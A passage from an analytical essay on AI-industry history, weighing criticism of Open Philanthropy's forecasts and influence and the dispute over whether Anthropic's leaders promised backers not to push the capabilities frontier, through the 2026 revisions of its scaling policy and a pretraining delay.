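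In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot when they expected AI to match humans. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those was 2034, 17 years away. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had been forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, an unusually demanding standard, so the arrival of impressive chatbots did not prove her wrong.

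The corrections about Open Philanthropy itself were more mixed. A researcher whose lab it had funded replied to the LessWrong copy of the post, agreeing that 30 years and a 10% risk were a fair summary of its outlook around 2020. But the researcher thought this outlook had made little difference to technical grants, because a funder gets more from preparing for the dangerous cases even if it thinks them unlikely. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI had at least a 10% chance of matching humans by 2036, and that this chance was an important reason for prioritizing the subject so highly. On that account, Open Philanthropy's median forecast did not determine its spending.

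Yudkowsky did not change his mind on the main point. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would sink within a week. He accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff had been sincere, but thought they had failed to notice how much their conclusions suited "our funders and friends". But Cotra's report predates Anthropic, so it cannot have been written to suit the company, though it could have suited its future founders.

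One commenter in the same discussion described a private talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning about its danger. The account is anonymous and concerns a confidential event. If it is accurate, at least some of the secrecy was meant to avoid speeding up the race, which complicates the charge about candour.

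The April 2026 exchange was also about whether to speak plainly or manage what others hear. Bensinger accused "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their fears to gain influence, refusing to plan for dangers that had not yet appeared, and dismissing international agreements too readily. Alexander replied that their fears were public. Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster at 50% and said that if everyone agreed with him there would probably be a pause, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

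Bensinger thought Anthropic should be judged by what it told the public most often and most prominently. A product announcement reaches far more people than a number its chief executive gives when an interviewer asks for one. This is a good standard for judging whether a company has warned people, but nobody in the exchange applied it systematically to either organisation.

Shlegeris objected that Bensinger had blamed one group for another's opinions. He wrote that Bensinger's description fitted Amodei and other Anthropic leaders fairly well, but not the researchers who had shaped Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI, such as Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith. He said these researchers had worried for years about losing control of AI and had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. Shlegeris estimated that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals below 5%, and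 that Open Philanthropy's researchers put it higher.

Habryka answered that most of the people on Shlegeris's list had left and that none had real authority at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. His best guess was that Bensinger's description was reasonably accurate for its chief executive, Alexander Berger. He had come to think that staff one level down held more sensible views, but in his experience this made surprisingly little difference to what the organisation did.

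Bensinger partly retracted his remarks, apologising for sloppy wording and for seeming to condemn all of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom he considered very reasonable. He kept his broader criticism of the culture, but was unsure how much of the blame belonged to Open Philanthropy and how much to Oxford or to the rationalists themselves.

### Whether these ties affected the race

A commenter on Habryka's 2024 post made the argument that most directly connects this dispute to the race. The commenter did not mind Open Philanthropy playing politics, but thought it had done so badly. According to the commenter, it had tried to stop people from explaining the danger of AI to policymakers, saying these people were too inexperienced, and had steered talent towards testing AI models and towards company policies like Anthropic's RSP. The commenter attributed that choice to too much trust in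 the labs. Such policies let companies continue as long as they meet their own conditions, so a funder that preferred them to binding limits would have left the race less constrained.

Muehlhauser counts the company policies, government safety institutes and controls on chip exports among the most concrete achievements so far, and credits them to years of quiet work. Habryka tentatively thinks this work did more harm than good. He thinks the company policies delayed regulation that would not depend on the labs, and that export controls helped drive the arms race between the United States and China. Only the export controls would have added pressure to the race directly. Neither man offered a way to measure these effects, and the United States had reasons to restrict chip sales that were unrelated to Open Philanthropy.

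The lost grants are even less likely to have sped up AI. Habryka's dates put the first losses around mid-2023 at the earliest, after ChatGPT had already started the race between companies. The campaign for a slowdown may have lost money and people as governments were starting to listen. But to show that this made AI arrive sooner, a critic would have to name a restriction that the groups that lost grants could have won with the money, and none of the participants has done so.

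## Whether Anthropic told backers it would not push the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would not push the capabilities frontier. In March 2024 the company announced a model it described as better than its rivals', and critics accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of winning support with an assurance he did not keep.

People who argue about this often mean different things by "pushing the frontier". It can mean training a model more capable than any other, even if the lab keeps it in-house for research, or it can mean releasing that model, which puts far more pressure on competitors. People also disagree about whether Amodei was describing a strategy, which a company may drop when circumstances change, or making a promise, which binds the company even when keeping it is against its interests.

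Suppose an executive tells an investor in 2022 that the company does not push the frontier, while its staff are testing an unreleased model better than anything on the market. The statement is true if it covers only the models the company releases, but false if it also covers the models it trains. If the company releases the world's best model two years later, the executive may still have described the 2022 strategy accurately. But if the statement was a promise that persuaded the investor to invest, the company has broken it.

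### What people heard, and when

Amodei discussed this in March 2022, a month before Anthropic's second funding round, on a podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. He said Anthropic should not race ahead or build far larger models than its competitors, and he wanted it to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind, but Amodei was giving his opinion of what it should do and did not rule out changing course.

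The most detailed account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI. Gwern talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on building models at or beyond the frontier to do safety research on them, but would release only second-best models to the public. It would wait for another company to release something better before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without adding to the race.

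By Gwern's account, the restriction applied to releases, not training. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted it because Claude 2, though it could take in unusually long documents, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. However, Gwern published this account about 17 months after the conversation, and Moskovitz had spoken up by then. Both of Anthropic's early funding rounds had also closed before the conversation, so Gwern's account is not evidence of what Amodei told backers before they invested.

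Moskovitz's account carries more weight because he invested his own money in Anthropic. Around the time of the March 2024 release, he said publicly that he had understood Anthropic to have a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. He later deleted the statement, but several people had read it. One of them asked whether his conversation with Amodei was before or after Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. The timing matters because only an assurance given before he invested in 2021 could have persuaded him to invest.

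In 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, reported that Nishad Singh of FTX, who took part in the April 2022 round, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. This report is second-hand, and it describes what Singh believed without quoting what he was told. Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to prospective employees, and that some of the people who heard it now think Amodei broke it.

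Anthropic's own account is clearer about what it did than about what it promised. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun to offer Claude to users because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This confirms that Anthropic was willing to train a model ahead of the public frontier and hold it back, as Gwern described. Claude may still have been slightly ahead when Anthropic released it, since the company said only that the gap had narrowed, not that it had closed.

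The sentence that critics quote most often comes from the same essay, in which Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Rationalists criticised the company on Twitter for going against this statement, and somebody wrote a song about it. But Anthropic was explaining why it kept research private, and it expressed a wish, which is weaker than a commitment. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic said that it planned to commit publicly to developing stronger models only if it could meet safety standards. It did not mention waiting for rivals.

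In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's essay, a commenter reported that an employee had recently told them Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, because that would speed up the race. The comment is useful evidence because it predates the argument over Claude 3, which gave people a reason to reinterpret old conversations. It also suggests that the idea was familiar inside the company and did not come only from Amodei's private talks.

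In April 2023 TechCrunch published extracts from a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One critic argued that Amodei could not honestly tell investors he hoped for an unbeatable lead while telling Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead.

Gwern saw no contradiction, because Anthropic could keep its best model private and still be too far ahead for a newcomer to catch. Suppose one company sells the best model and Anthropic sells the second best. A newcomer that spends $10 billion to overtake them risks failure, because both can cut their prices or release improvements they have been holding back. The two statements are then compatible only if "anyone" excludes the leading company, which is a strained reading of a pitch for billions of dollars. The pitch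 is good evidence that by spring 2023 Anthropic was planning to compete hard, but weaker evidence of what Amodei intended in 2022, before ChatGPT changed the market.

### Why Claude 3 set off the argument

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, said that it outperformed its competitors, and promised frequent updates over the following months. A LessWrong critic replied that the announcement was misleading because Anthropic had either exaggerated Claude 3's performance, or had outperformed its rivals and so broken with the restraint it had led people to expect.

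Others doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. One commenter pointed out that, except on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it did not score much better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old. It scored worse than a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in November 2023. OpenAI was also presumably training a stronger model, so a company could match its public models and still be behind it. Another participant thought Anthropic was pushing the frontier slightly but advertising this heavily, which would still put pressure on rivals.

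The dispute over Claude 3's benchmarks matters less now because Anthropic later stopped following the policy that Gwern described, if it had ever adopted it. Samin wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's new models routinely advanced the frontier, and Amodei now writes of the company's "commercial lead".

### What Anthropic's defenders say

Nobody in these debates has produced a public promise by Anthropic to stay behind its rivals. Even the critic who called the Claude 3 announcement misleading said they knew of none. The critic blamed Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it would stay behind, when that impression helped it recruit engineers who did not want to join a race.

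An Anthropic employee who defended the company never had the impression that it would avoid pushing the frontier. Before joining, the employee understood that the strategy was to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities when that helped safety research. Other staff later told a LessWrong commenter that avoiding the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been one of the company's practical priorities a couple of years earlier.

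*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a similar history from a more critical position. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing forward was desirable. Zarkesh joined after Claude 3 and so did not witness the early years, but this account supports the staff who remembered a past priority and makes it harder to argue that outsiders imagined it.

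Defenders also point to the RSP, which originally let Anthropic build stronger models only as fast as it could put suitable safety measures in place. Anthropic could release a model far ahead of everyone else's if its safeguards were good enough, but had to stop if they weren't, even if it was in last place. The policy therefore made no promise about Anthropic's place in the race. One critic had read it as an extra limit on a company that would stay at or behind the frontier anyway, and complained that Anthropic never announced it had dropped the older restraint. Gwern concluded from the argument that it would have been wise to read the RSP more carefully.

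Some commenters blamed the audience. One thought that as people repeated the story, they turned a leaning into a policy and then into a promise. Another suggested that rationalists treat statements about the future as vows, while most people treat them as plans that may change. A latecomer to the debate doubted that anyone had believed such a promise, since hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions from investors could keep it. Someone replied that the promise had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when there was much less money to be made, and that some investors and early collaborators had believed it.

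These explanations are more plausible for people who heard the story at a party than for Moskovitz and Gwern. Both talked to Amodei themselves, so they could have misremembered the conversation, but they weren't relying on someone else's retelling.

### Six explanations

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter, probably Raymond Arnold, who helps run the site, listed six possible explanations for what had happened. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into Amodei's remarks. Amodei might have expressed himself badly, or he might have meant what he said and later changed his mind. He might have chosen vague words to reassure an important backer without committing himself. He might also have lied outright, or deceived himself.

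The evidence is strongest against the idea that Amodei was completely misunderstood. Two very different people reached the same conclusion after talking to him, an employee described a similar aim in 2023, and Anthropic had held Claude back. But the two could have been right about the strategy and wrong to treat it as a promise. Nobody has published Amodei's exact words to either of them, so the public evidence doesn't rule this out.

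A change of mind at Anthropic fits the dates best. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the following spring Anthropic was telling investors about a lead that nobody could close. One commenter independently proposed that the strategy had changed in late 2022 or early 2023. This would not necessarily clear Amodei, because, as the list's author pointed out, if he had made a real commitment and then abandoned it, later denials that it had existed would be closer to lies.

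Amodei lied in 2022 only if he was already planning to release models ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic could have released Claude before ChatGPT that year and gained a great deal of attention and investment, but it did not, which is evidence against such a plan. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) gives weak evidence for one. Ivan Vendrov took a junior job at Anthropic in October 2022, when it had about forty people, and left in May 2023. He recalls that by November 2022 the company was pursuing dull commercial uses such as customer support, to earn revenue that would help it raise money and train bigger models. He wrote this from memory four years later, and a company can sell customer support with a second-best model, so his account does not show that Amodei was lying to Gwern.

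The public evidence is not enough to tell whether Amodei worded things clumsily, was deliberately vague or deceived himself. Any of these would leave a backer with a strong impression but no written promise. Messages or notes from the time might show what he intended, but none are public.

The commenter thought these distinctions mattered less than they seem to, arguing that even careless wording is serious when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that most of the explanations give people a reason to be wary of Amodei's other reassurances. The commenter had once raised Moskovitz's story with several Anthropic employees, who agreed that it was odd and changed the subject. The commenter regretted letting them do so. Such wariness is sensible for someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, but the argument does not show that Amodei was deceitful, because that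 depends on what he meant at the time.

Another participant, probably Shlegeris, thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour, but that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier. The participant also thought the world would probably be worse if Anthropic's staff had resisted more. A broken assurance can lead to a good result, but backers who gave money or labour because of that assurance did not get to choose whether to take part in the race.

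### What changed in 2026

Anthropic also changed its written commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally under those conditions. It also includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

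Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, defended the new version of the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company had always been free to revise it, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

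The revision weakens one defence of Anthropic, though it is not direct evidence of what Amodei told Moskovitz. In 2024, defenders told disappointed supporters to rely on the written policy instead of private impressions. Two years later, readers of the written policy had also mistaken a revisable plan for a binding one. This time, however, Anthropic announced and explained the change, as critics had asked it to do about pushing the frontier.

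Moskovitz's latest public comments are more about the race than the assurance. He gave The New York Times his statement about investing to promote safety, and according to the article that Jacobine reproduced, he had also posted several times that he worried Anthropic was advancing too quickly for society to control. His statement to the newspaper shows that the company's conduct has disappointed him, but he doesn't accuse Amodei in it of breaking a promise, and it can't replace the deleted statement as evidence that there was one.

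Anthropic now describes its aim in a way that allows it to lead the field. A spokesperson told Fortune that it wanted to show a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that it works better if Anthropic is the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, though he thought its record vindicated the strategy overall.

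That is a clear admission that the worry behind the alleged assurance was sound. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But in the essay's account of Anthropic's strategy, he did not mention a policy of releasing only second-best models, explain when the company had decided that leading was acceptable, or say what he had told Gwern in 2022.

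His earlier essay that autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic had said that it might prefer AI to arrive over centuries instead of years or decades. These positions are compatible, since a person can wish for slower progress without thinking a pause would help. But they suggest that anyone who read Anthropic's wish as a plan to slow down assumed more than its leader believed, at least as he now remembers it.

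The second essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage posted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said the company needed time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

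Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The training delay also differs from the restraint Gwern described. In 2022 Gwern understood that Anthropic would train at the frontier but wait for a rival to release first. In 2026 Anthropic delayed training until it met its own safety standard, and it did not promise to let anyone else go first.
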